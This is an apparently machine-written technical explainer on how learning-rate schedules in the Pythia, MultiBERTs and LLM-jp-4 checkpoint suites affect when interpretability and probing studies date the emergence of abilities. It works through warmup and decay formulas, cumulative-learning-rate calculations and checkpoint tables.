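# Learning-rate schedules in public checkpoint suites, and what they mean for findings about when language models learn

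## What are checkpoint suites and learning-rate schedules?

A checkpoint suite is a set of language models that come with many copies saved during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, contains the model's weights at one training step. Researchers use these suites to find out when a model acquires an ability or an internal mechanism. The most common suites in this work are Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI), MultiBERTs (from researchers at Google), and the models of the LLM360 project.

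The learning rate is the number that scales each update of the weights. Developers raise and lower it during a run according to a plan called the learning-rate schedule. A later checkpoint has been trained on more text than an earlier one from the same run, and because of the schedule, it was usually also saved at a different learning rate.

### Steps, batches and tokens

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each training step, the training program draws a batch of token sequences, has the model predict tokens in them, and computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. It then changes every weight slightly to lower the loss.

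Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every model in *Pythia* for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. Each step used a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens in total, so step 1,000 corresponds to about 2.1 billion tokens. The conversion is different in suites with other batch sizes.

The Pythia suite has 154 checkpoints per model: one from before the first training step, one each at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step after that. It has none between steps 512 and 1,000.

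To resume a run exactly where it stopped, a developer also needs the optimizer state, which consists of the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Public releases do not always include it, so Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, reset the optimizer state at the start of each training phase. Most studies of checkpoints only measure the model, and the weights are enough for that.

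### From gradient to update

The simplest training rule is gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the set of all the weights at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, and $g_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the current batch rises fastest. Under this rule a gradient ten times as large moves the weights ten times as far, so the learning rate alone is a poor guide to the size of a step.

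Language models mostly train with Adam, an algorithm from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, or with a close variant. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The hats show that both averages have been corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient grows tenfold, $\hat m_t$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ both grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same. When recent gradients for a weight agree, the ratio is close to 1 or −1 and the weight moves by about $\eta_t$. When they flip sign from batch to batch, $\hat m_t$ shrinks towards zero but $\hat v_t$ does not, so the weight barely moves.

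Kingma and Ba conclude that, under Adam, the learning rate is approximately the furthest any weight can move in one step. The exception is a weight whose gradient has been zero at every earlier step, for which the limit is about 3.2 times the learning rate with their default settings. The schedule therefore roughly limits how fast the weights can change at each point in training, which is why it matters so much for language models.

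*Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) calls a variant named AdamW the primary optimizer for pretraining. AdamW also multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta_t\lambda$ at every step, where $\lambda$ is a constant, typically 0.1. The learning rate therefore sets both how fast old weights shrink and how fast new updates come in.

### The parts of a schedule

Most schedules begin with a warmup, the opening steps in which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its highest value, the peak rate. With $T_w$ for the last step of warmup, the usual straight-line warmup is

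$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{peak}} \cdot \frac{t}{T_w} \qquad (t \le T_w)$$

Warmups are short. Ibrahim and colleagues give 0.1% to 0.5% of all steps as the usual length, and use 1% themselves.

Researchers have offered several reasons for warmup, including that the first gradients come from random weights and may not point in a useful direction, and that Adam's early averages rest on too few batches to be reliable. Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, compared warmups across several architectures, including transformers, and found that the main benefit by far is letting the network tolerate a higher peak rate.

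Their explanation is based on sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. In plain gradient descent, a step overshoots once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the sharpness. A rising rate can exceed this threshold, and the loss then jumps temporarily until the weights move to a flatter region, where training is stable at the higher rate. In other cases the sharpness falls by itself early on, and a slow warmup gives it time to fall. Adam behaves similarly, but the relevant curvature is rescaled. For a given peak rate, lengthening the warmup improved performance only marginally. These experiments used image datasets and the WikiText corpus, so they are much smaller than the pretraining runs behind the suites.

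After warmup comes the decay, the planned fall of the learning rate to a lowest value, the floor. With $T$ for the last step of the run, a cosine decay follows

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{floor}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\eta_{\text{peak}} - \eta_{\text{floor}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,(t - T_w)}{T - T_w}\right) \qquad (t > T_w)$$

and a linear decay follows

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{peak}} - (\eta_{\text{peak}} - \eta_{\text{floor}})\,\frac{t - T_w}{T - T_w} \qquad (t > T_w)$$

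The case for decay is easiest to see in a result that Bergsma and colleagues take from optimization theory. For gradient descent at a constant rate $\eta$ on a bowl-shaped loss, the expected distance from the best possible loss is at most

$$(1 - \eta\mu)^t \,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2 + \eta\sigma^2$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting point, $\theta_*$ the best one, $\mu$ a measure of curvature and $\sigma^2$ a bound on the noise in the gradients. The first term is what remains of the random starting weights, and a high rate removes it faster. The second term is noise from working on one batch at a time, and a high rate makes it larger. Early in training the first term dominates, later the second, so it pays to start high and come down. A language model's loss is not bowl-shaped, and the bound serves only as a guide, but their experiments on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters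 fit the same account.

There is less agreement on how far the learning rate should fall. Bergsma and colleagues describe cosine decay to 10% of the peak rate as the common choice, with Pythia among their examples, whereas *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives zero as a frequent final value. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiments, linear decay to zero performed best. A 610-million-parameter model trained with that schedule on 80 tokens per parameter reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per parameter with decay to 10% of the peak.

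Both formulas contain $T$, so the developer has to fix the length of the run before the decay begins. Bergsma and colleagues treat it as well established that stopping partway through a long schedule gives a worse model than completing a shorter one, in which the learning rate reaches its minimum at the last step. A checkpoint from halfway through a cosine run is therefore a poor substitute for the final model from a run half as long.

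The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) gets around this. It holds the peak rate for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. With $T_c$ for the step at which the decay starts, and the linear decay that Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, use, it reads

$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\text{peak}} \cdot t / T_w & t \le T_w \\ \eta_{\text{peak}} & T_w < t \le T_c \\ \eta_{\text{peak}} - (\eta_{\text{peak}} - \eta_{\text{floor}})\,\dfrac{t - T_c}{T - T_c} & t > T_c \end{cases}$$

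Hu and colleagues, who named the schedule in *MiniCPM* (2024), allow the rate to follow any falling curve in the last part. This decay typically takes up about 20% of training, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025). The developer doesn't have to choose $T$ until the decay starts, and can later go back to the constant stretch and continue training from there. Wen and colleagues, in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024), describe a main branch with a constant rate and side branches with a falling rate, which split off whenever someone wants a usable model. The schedule produces an unusual loss curve, which falls slowly during the constant stretch and then steeply once the rate starts to drop.

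The table shows how much these schedules can differ at the same point in a run. It gives the learning rate as a percentage of its peak, with progress counted from the end of warmup.

| Schedule | 10% of the way | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, floor at 10% of peak | 98 | 87 | 55 | 23 | 12 | 10 |
| Linear, floor at zero | 90 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| WSD, linear decay to zero over the last fifth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

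### How a study dates a change

A developmental study of a language model applies one test to a series of checkpoints and plots the score against the training step.

The test may be a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the model's internal activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs at step 2,000 but not at step 200, researchers infer that the information became readable between those steps.

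Other studies look for a circuit, a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Much of this work concerns induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one, and an induction head is an attention head that helps continue a repeated sequence. If "Okafor" followed "Maren" earlier in the text, then at the next "Maren" the head attends to "Okafor" and makes it a likelier prediction. A researcher can test for induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measuring how strongly each head, during the second copy, attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

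A behavioural test scores only a model's output. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) uses this kind of test to track how well Pythia models of eight sizes retrieve earlier text word for word, at 18 of the available checkpoints. The selected checkpoints are close together early in training and further apart later. For example, the selection goes from step 10,000 to step 30,000, and from step 50,000 to step 100,000.

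From such a curve researchers read an onset date, the step, token count or fraction of training at which the score first passes a stated threshold. How much the date depends on that threshold is easy to underestimate. Take an invented probe for a yes-or-no property, where guessing gives 50%, on a run with checkpoints at the same steps as Pythia's:

| Step | 0 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 143,000 |
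|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 50% | 52% | 58% | 74% | 86% | 90% | 91% | 92% |

For the same model, the onset is at step 1,000 with a threshold of 60%, step 2,000 with 80%, and step 3,000 with 90%.

The spacing of the checkpoints also adds error. Accuracy passed 60% between steps 512 and 1,000, and a straight line between the two scores would put the crossing near step 573. If the developers had saved a checkpoint only every 5,000 steps, accuracy would appear to pass all three thresholds at step 5,000, and a gradual rise would look like a single jump.

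Suppose the invented run has a warmup of 1,500 steps. At step 1,000 the learning rate is two thirds of its peak and still rising, and by step 2,000 the warmup is over. A researcher who chose the 60% threshold would correctly report that the property appears during warmup, and one who chose 80% would correctly report that it appears soon after warmup ends.

### Two quantities on one axis

Readers naturally take the training step on the horizontal axis of such a plot as a measure of how much data the model has learned from, but within a single run it also determines the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues found that Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more begin to do better on tasks whose terms are frequent in the training data only after step 65,000, or 45% of the way through training. On a cosine decay to 10% of the peak learning rate, the rate at that point is a little over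 60% of its peak. This timing isn't evidence that the falling rate contributed to the change, since every step falls somewhere on the schedule, but the plot alone doesn't rule that out.

One response is to measure training progress by the cumulative learning rate, which is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, argue that this is a more faithful measure than the number of steps. In the invented run, the first 512 steps of warmup add up to no more than 87 steps at the peak rate. The two measures also differ after warmup. Halfway through the remaining steps, the cosine schedule in the earlier table has accumulated 76% of its total learning rate, while the WSD schedule has accumulated only 56%. Li and colleagues derived their result for a simple regression model and then checked it against the loss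 curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. But loss is an average over all tokens, so a measure that works well for loss may not work well for predicting when a particular circuit appears.

If a study finds that a property emerges at a certain step, the property might have emerged under a different schedule at the same step, after the same number of tokens, or at the same cumulative learning rate. A single run cannot distinguish these possibilities, because all three quantities increase together during training.

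## Which schedule did each suite use?

To place a checkpoint on its schedule, a researcher needs the warmup length, the peak rate, the shape of the decay, the floor and the run length. Biderman and colleagues publish a configuration table for Pythia that contains most of these. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the warmup and the peak and otherwise relies on the defaults in Google's code for BERT, an earlier type of language model that fills in hidden words. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest suite compared here, two models trained mainly on English, Japanese and code with a warmup-stable-decay schedule.

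The table compares these suites but omits OLMo and the LLM360 models. LLM-jp-4 has two columns because its models were trained with different batch sizes. The 8B model is an ordinary transformer, and the 32B-A3B model is a mixture of experts that uses only 3.8 billion of its 32.1 billion parameters for each token.

| | Pythia | MultiBERTs | LLM-jp-4 8B | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining steps | 143,000 | 2,000,000 | 3,500,000 | 2,000,000 |
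| Tokens per step | 2.1M | 0.13M | 2.1M, later 8.4M | 4.2M, later 8.4M |
| Pretraining tokens | 300B | 262B | 10.5T | 10.5T |
| Warmup, steps | 1,430 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Warmup, tokens | 3.0B | 1.3B | 4.2B | 8.4B |
| Warmup, share of tokens | 1% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| Peak rate | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10 \times 10^{-4}$, by size | $1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
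| Decay | cosine | straight line (default of the BERT code) | constant, then one minus square root | constant, then one minus square root |
| Floor | 10% of peak | zero (default of the BERT code) | zero | zero |
| Later stages | none | none | mid-training at half the peak rate, then to zero | mid-training at half the peak rate, then to zero |
| Checkpoints per model | 154 | 28, for five of the 25 models | no count in the account of pretraining | no count in the account of pretraining |
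| Checkpoints during warmup | 12 | 0 | not known | not known |

Ibrahim and colleagues' usual range for warmup was 0.1% to 0.5% of all steps. Pythia's warmup is 1% of its steps, twice the top of that range. LLM-jp-4's 8B model spends less than 0.1% of its steps on warmup, though its warmup is longer than Pythia's in both steps and tokens.

The same step number can correspond to very different learning rates. At step 1,000, a Pythia model is at 70% of its peak rate, an LLM-jp-4 model at 50%, and a MultiBERTs model at 10%. The suites also differ at the same token count. After 3.0 billion tokens, Pythia has just reached its peak, the 8B LLM-jp-4 model is a little over 70% of the way to its peak, the 32B-A3B model is 36% of the way, and the MultiBERTs models are well past warmup.

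### Pythia's warmup

Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia with GPT-NeoX, an open-source library in which the user sets the warmup as a share of all steps. Pythia uses the default of 1%, so its warmup ends at step 1,430, after about 3.0 billion tokens. An informal account that circulates online gives 10%, but the configuration table in Biderman and colleagues rules this out, because its warmup value is below 0.1. A 10% warmup would end at step 14,300, so anything that researchers have dated to the first few thousand steps would fall well within it.

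Twelve of the 154 checkpoints date from the warmup: the untrained model, the ten from step 1 to step 512, and step 1,000. A total of 154 is large by the standards of the field. Biderman and colleagues surveyed other model families and found that the model with the fewest public checkpoints had 30 in GPT-Neo, eight in BLOOM and two in OPT. When a BLOOM run became unstable, its developers went back to an earlier point and skipped the text that had caused the problem, so the data differ slightly between BLOOM models in ways that nobody recorded.

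Even Pythia has few checkpoints near the peak learning rate. The learning rate is at 36% of its peak at step 512 and 70% at step 1,000. The next checkpoint is at step 2,000, 570 steps after warmup ends. If a property is missing at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000, it may have appeared before or after the peak, and the released checkpoints can't show which.

The earliest checkpoints have barely moved from their random starting weights. Under Adam, a weight moves by roughly the learning rate at most in one step, so the cumulative learning rate is a rough ceiling on how far any single weight has travelled. For Pythia's smallest and largest models it comes to:

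| Up to | 70M model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|
| Step 64 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Step 512 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| End of warmup (step 1,430) | 0.7 | 0.09 |

Sellam and colleagues drew the starting weights of the MultiBERTs at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. A change of 0.0015 is small by comparison. A model at step 64 may still have learned something, because a wide network can change its output through tiny changes to many weights at once. But a probe that succeeds at such an early checkpoint may well succeed on the untrained model too. Running the same probe at step 0 would test this.

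### Peak rates by model size

All Pythia models use the same warmup, cosine decay and data order, but their peak learning rate falls as the models get larger. The rates below are in units of $10^{-4}$.

| Model | Peak rate | Rate at step 512 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 10.0 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 160M | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.60 |
| 410M | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| 1B | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| 1.4B | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
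| 2.8B | 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 6.9B | 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 12B | 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The 70M model's learning rate rises above the 12B model's peak at about step 172, early in warmup, and stays above it for nearly all of training. Even its minimum, $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$, is only a little below that peak. If a study compares the two models at step 512, they have seen the same text and completed the same share of warmup, but the 70M model's learning rate is more than eight times the 12B model's.

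### Two possible curves for Pythia's decay

Biderman and colleagues' configuration table specifies a cosine, a decay length of 143,000 steps and a minimum of 0.1 times the peak. Two different curves fit that description. The training program may scale the cosine so that it arrives at the floor on the last step, as in the formula given earlier for cosine decay. Or it may run the cosine all the way down to zero and substitute the floor for any value that is lower:

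$$\eta_t = \max\left(0.1\,\eta_{\text{peak}},\;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_{\text{peak}}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,(t - T_w)}{T - T_w}\right)\right) \qquad (t > T_w)$$

GPT-NeoX does contain such a cut-off. According to its documentation, the scheduler clips any rate below the minimum, and the code applies this clip after computing the ordinary decay curves. The clip would never affect a scaled cosine, because that curve doesn't go below the minimum. The library doesn't build the minimum into every curve, though, since the formula for the scheduler's exponential decay leaves it out.

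Biderman and colleagues released the current models on 31 March 2023. The line of code for cosine decay in the version of GPT-NeoX they used for those models would show which curve the learning rate followed. The informal account that wrongly gives a 10% warmup also has the rate reach its minimum at the end of training, as on the scaled curve. That error makes the account weak evidence, so both curves remain possible.

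The next table gives the position of selected checkpoints on each curve, as a percentage of the peak rate.

| Step | Tokens | Scaled to end at the floor | Cut off at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.27B | 9 | 9 |
| 256 | 0.54B | 18 | 18 |
| 512 | 1.1B | 36 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 2.1B | 70 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 4.2B | 100 | 100 |
| 13,000 | 27B | 99 | 98 |
| 20,000 | 42B | 96 | 96 |
| 39,000 | 82B | 85 | 84 |
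| 50,000 | 105B | 76 | 74 |
| 65,000 | 136B | 62 | 58 |
| 91,000 | 191B | 37 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 210B | 29 | 21 |
| 117,000 | 245B | 17 | 10 |
| 130,000 | 273B | 12 | 10 |
| 143,000 | 300B | 10 | 10 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for anything that happens in the first 40,000 steps. The two curves are furthest apart near step 114,000, where the scaled curve is at 19% of the peak rate and the other has just reached 10%. If the library cut the cosine off, the learning rate was constant for the last 29,000 steps, about a fifth of the run. The 29 checkpoints from step 115,000 onwards would then all have the same rate, so a falling rate could not explain a change between any two of them. It could on the scaled curve, where the rate nearly halves over the same steps.

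Biderman and colleagues ran their own study of term frequency on six of these checkpoints, spaced 26,000 steps apart from step 13,000 to step 143,000. They place a change after step 65,000, so it lies somewhere between that step and step 91,000. On the scaled curve, the learning rate falls from 62% to 37% of its peak over that interval. Step 65,000 is 45% of the way through training by step count, but 71% by cumulative learning rate, or 75% if the library cut the cosine off.

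### Pythia's versions and files

Biderman and colleagues released a preliminary version of Pythia, now called v0, and then retrained every model. In v0, the learning rate decayed to 10% of its peak for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models. The 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of 4 million tokens, so a given step number in those runs corresponds to twice as much text as in the current runs. The v0 runs also lacked the checkpoints before step 1,000.

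The v0 models are still public. In its model card for the 12B model, EleutherAI reports no difference in benchmark performance between the versions. A study from before 31 March 2023 will have used v0, even if it refers only to "Pythia". The difference between the two 12B schedules depends on how the library handled the cosine curve, which is unresolved. If the library scaled the curve, the learning rates diverge gradually from the end of warmup, but if it cut the curve off, the schedules are identical until about step 114,000.

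Each size also comes in a standard and a "deduplicated" variant. For the deduplicated models, Biderman and colleagues removed near-copies of documents from the training data, which left about 207 billion tokens. These models also train on 300 billion tokens, so they go through the data about one and a half times, starting the second pass near step 98,700. At that point, the learning rate is about 30% of its peak on the scaled curve and 22% on the other. A change in memorization around then in a deduplicated model could come from repeated text. The standard model of the same size is a useful comparison because it does not start a second pass.

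That comparison may not be possible for the 2.8B model. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a post on a personal website about an attempt to repeat that run, reports that the public checkpoints of the standard 2.8B model are corrupt. In the single-file formats, every checkpoint has the same weights, which are almost identical to the final weights of the deduplicated model. In the format that splits the weights across several files, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint at the same step. The deduplicated checkpoints are sound, according to the same post.

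A researcher who loaded the single-file versions would see no change between the first checkpoint and the last, which is hard to miss. With the split files, the researcher would see a normal-looking curve and attribute it to the wrong training data. This is one person's report, but it is easy to check by comparing weights, which should differ between checkpoints from different steps and between the standard and deduplicated models.

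### MultiBERTs

MultiBERTs is a set of 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained to see how much results on BERT depend on chance. The models share the same settings and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each trained for 2 million steps on batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens, or 131,072 tokens per step. The number of tokens per step is constant because the MultiBERTs use full-length sequences from the start, whereas the original BERT used 128-token sequences for the first 90% of training.

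Token counts still aren't directly comparable with Pythia's. Pythia is trained to predict every token from those before it, while BERT is trained to predict only the tokens hidden from it, up to 80 of the 512 in a sequence. One BERT step therefore contains at most 20,480 predictions, and the whole warmup covers 1.3 billion tokens of text but only about 200 million predictions.

The learning rate climbs to $1 \times 10^{-4}$ over the first 10,000 steps. Sellam and colleagues don't give the shape or floor of the schedule after that, but they say they kept the default values for all other parameters except the number of steps and the sequence length. The default in Google's BERT code is a linear decay that reaches zero at the last step. On that schedule, the rate is about 99% of its peak at step 20,000, 90% at step 200,000 and 50% at step 1,000,000.

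Sellam and colleagues released 28 intermediate checkpoints each for five of the 25 models. They saved one every 20,000 steps up to step 200,000 and one every 100,000 steps after that. The first checkpoint comes 10,000 steps after warmup ends, so no analysis of the public checkpoints can observe a MultiBERTs model during warmup. If a property is already present at step 20,000, an analysis can only establish that it appeared before then.

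Later in the run the checkpoints are further apart, and the rate falls by about 5% of its peak from one to the next. Because the fall is even, we wouldn't expect the drop in the rate to have an unusual effect between any particular pair of neighbouring checkpoints. We would expect this in parts of a Pythia run, where the fall is uneven. On the scaled curve, the rate falls by about 25% of its peak between steps 65,000 and 91,000 but by only 7% between steps 117,000 and 143,000.

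The five runs help measure how much chance affects when a property appears. If it appears at step 60,000 in one run and step 120,000 in another, the starting weights or the order of the data can move it that far. Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all five use the same schedule. A property could appear at the same step in every run and still appear at a different step if the warmup were longer. The Mistral project's GPT-2 models (no relation to the company Mistral AI) have a similar purpose. Sellam and colleagues describe them as ten models with intermediate checkpoints from different stages of pretraining.

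### LLM-jp-4

To keep the length of the run open, Liu and colleagues held the rate at its peak after the 2,000 steps of warmup and lowered it to zero only on side branches, whenever they needed a finished model. On those branches they used a curve called one-minus-square-root decay. With $T_c$ and $T$ again for the start and end of the decay, it reads

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\text{peak}}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{t - T_c}{T - T_c}}\right) \qquad (T_c < t \le T)$$

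Under this schedule, the learning rate falls fastest at the start. It is at 90% of its peak after 1% of the decay, 50% after a quarter, 29% after half and 13% after three quarters. A linear decay would be at 99%, 75%, 50% and 25% at the same points. For the 8B model, the first decay takes 100,000 steps, so the rate halves within 25,000 steps, or about 52 billion tokens. Checkpoints at wider intervals would miss most of the fall.

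The 8B model went through the following stages. "Mid-training" is the developers' name for a stage after pretraining in which half of the data is new, much of it instructions and answers.

| Stage | Steps | Tokens per step | Tokens | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, phase 1 | 3,000,000 | 2.1M | 6.3T | warmup to $3 \times 10^{-4}$, constant, then to zero over the last 100,000 steps |
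| Pretraining, phase 2 | 500,000 | 8.4M | 4.2T | constant at $3 \times 10^{-4}$, then to zero over the last 50,000 steps |
| Mid-training, stage 1 | 100,000 | 8.4M | 0.84T | warmup to $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ over 2,000 steps, then constant |
| Mid-training, stage 2 | 25,000 | 8.4M | 0.21T | constant at $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Mid-training, stage 3 | 25,000 | 8.4M | 0.21T | from $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ to zero |

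In phase 1, the learning rate is the same at every checkpoint of the main run between step 2,000 and step 2,900,000, which is almost 97% of the phase. Differences between two of these checkpoints therefore can't come from a change in the rate, which makes the run much better than Pythia for dating slow changes. The constant stretch begins after only 4.2 billion tokens, but anything the model learns about as early as Pythia does could still fall within the warmup.

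Liu and colleagues ended decay branches of the 8B model at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens (steps 1,000,000, 2,000,000 and 3,000,000). Two versions of the model therefore exist at step 1,000,000, one from the main run with the learning rate at its peak and one from the decay branch with the learning rate at zero. Both have trained on the same number of tokens, so a study of "the model at step 1,000,000" has to state which version it tested.

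The phase 2 data contain more mathematics and code than the phase 1 data. The batch is also four times as large at the same peak rate, so the 8B model's cumulative learning rate grows only a quarter as fast per token. There may also be a second warmup. Liu and colleagues chose the fully decayed branch as the final model of phase 1, and they started phase 2 from "the corresponding Phase 1 checkpoint". If that checkpoint is the final model, the rate fell to zero and rose back to $3 \times 10^{-4}$ at the boundary. If it came from the main run instead, its weights had not been through a decay. A jump at this boundary could therefore be due to the data, the batch size or possibly the learning rate.

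The rate reaches zero again at the end of phase 2. For mid-training, Liu and colleagues compared the full peak rate with a half and a third of it. They chose half because its advantage on the English tests was larger than the full rate's advantage on the Japanese ones. The model then trains on longer texts, first up to 16,384 tokens and then up to 65,536, and the final decay coincides with the second extension. An ability that appears in the last 25,000 steps could be partly due to the longer texts, the falling rate or both.

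The 32B-A3B model goes through the same stages on the same data mixtures, with a peak learning rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ and half that in mid-training. In phase 1, its batches are twice as large and it takes half as many steps, so its step 500,000 corresponds to step 1,000,000 of the 8B model in tokens. Its phase 1 decay takes 50,000 steps, which is the same 0.21 trillion tokens. The warmup is the only setting that Liu and colleagues did not rescale. It lasts 2,000 steps in both models, so the larger model has trained on twice as many tokens by the time it reaches its peak rate.

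## How does the learning rate change what is found in a checkpoint?

Under a different schedule, a model might have learned something earlier or later, or its weights at a given checkpoint might be larger, scatter more widely around their average position, or have moved further since the previous checkpoint. Each effect distorts some measurements more than others, so the risk to a finding depends on how the researcher measured the change as well as on when it happened.

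### Speed

Suppose that a property appears as soon as the cumulative learning rate reaches some fixed value. In a linear warmup of $W$ steps, the rate at step $t$ is $t/W$ of its peak. Adding up these fractions gives the cumulative rate in units of steps at the peak rate:

$$C(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \frac{s}{W} \approx \frac{t^2}{2W} \qquad (t \le W)$$

In Pythia, where $W$ is 1,430, step 500 corresponds to 87 peak-rate steps and step 1,000 to 350. An event that requires $C$ peak-rate steps happens at step $t = \sqrt{2WC}$, so halving the warmup divides the step of the event by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. Multiplying the peak rate by 4 makes the sum grow four times as fast, so the event requires a quarter as many peak-rate steps and happens at half the original step.

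These rules apply only if the event still falls within the warmup after the change. By the end of warmup the sum is $W/2$, and it then grows by about one per step while the rate stays near its peak, so the event occurs at $t = C + W/2$. For an event in this period, halving the warmup brings it forward by $W/4$ steps, or 358 steps for Pythia, no matter how late it occurs.

| Event in the original run | Warmup halved | Warmup doubled | Peak rate times 4 |
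|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | 354 | 707 | 250 |
| Step 1,000 | 707 | 1,414 | 500 |
| Step 3,000 | 2,643 | 3,715 | 1,278 |
| Step 20,000 | 19,643 | 20,715 | 5,536 |

The table uses Pythia's warmup and ignores the slight decay by step 20,000. On this clock, the warmup length matters a lot for events in the first few thousand steps and very little after that, while the peak rate matters throughout. Some of these shifts could be undetectable in Pythia's checkpoints. For example, a property that appears at step 354 and one that appears at step 500 both show up first in the checkpoint at step 512. When each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the one before, a shift by a factor of 1.4 changes which checkpoint first shows the property only about half the time.

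A change in speed affects probes, circuit tests and benchmarks alike, because the model itself is further along.

Li and colleagues call the continuous version of this sum "intrinsic time". When they rewrite their equation for gradient descent in intrinsic time, the learning rate drops out of the average motion of the weights and remains only in the noise. In their regression model, the gap between the expected loss and the minimum that noisy labels allow behaves, up to constant factors, like

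$$\text{error from model size} + e(t) + \int_0^t K(t-z)\,\left[e(z) + \sigma^2\right]\gamma(z)\,dz$$

Here $t$ is intrinsic time and $e(t)$ is the part of the target that the model has not yet learned. The integral is the noise that the model has picked up and not yet lost. In it, $\gamma(z)$ is the learning rate divided by the batch size at time $z$, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, and $K$ shrinks as the noise gets older. Two runs at the same intrinsic time have therefore learned the same amount of the target, but their losses can differ because one may have picked up more noise recently. Even in this theory, runs with different schedules reach a given loss at the same intrinsic time only if the schedules also inject similar noise.

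The clock should also fail in several other cases. The regression model only learns how to weight a fixed set of features, whereas a transformer has to build its features, so the theory gives no direct reason for an induction head to form at a fixed clock reading. The theory also assumes plain gradient descent with a small learning rate. In a real run, a higher rate can exceed the stability threshold that Kalra and Barkeshli describe, and the extra movement is then overshoot. The supply of data is another limit. If a word occurs once in a billion tokens, doubling the learning rate does not make it appear after fewer tokens.

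There is some experimental support for this. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained with different learning rates for the readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the median step at which the readout's features peaked. Halving the warmup made no visible difference, though the checkpoints were widely spaced.

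### Noise

The learning rate also determines how far the weights scatter. Take a single weight $x$ with the loss $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The best value is zero and the true gradient is $hx$, but each batch gives a gradient with a random error $\xi_t$ of variance $\sigma^2$. Gradient descent then follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,(h x_t + \xi_t) = (1 - \eta h)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t$$

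The error is independent of $x_t$, so the variances add:

$$V_{t+1} = (1 - \eta h)^2\, V_t + \eta^2\sigma^2$$

Each step shrinks the existing scatter and adds some more. The two balance when $V_{t+1} = V_t$, which gives

$$V = \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{1 - (1-\eta h)^2} = \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{h\,(2 - \eta h)}$$

With $h = \sigma^2 = 1$, the variance of the weight is 0.053 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0050 at 0.01. Cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces the variance by about 90% without changing the weight's average value.

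*Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) proves a general version of this formula for $0 < \eta h < 2$. At higher rates, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the variance grows without limit. The proof also shows that the scatter would grow as the learning rate fell if every step added noise of a fixed size, rather than gradient noise multiplied by the rate.

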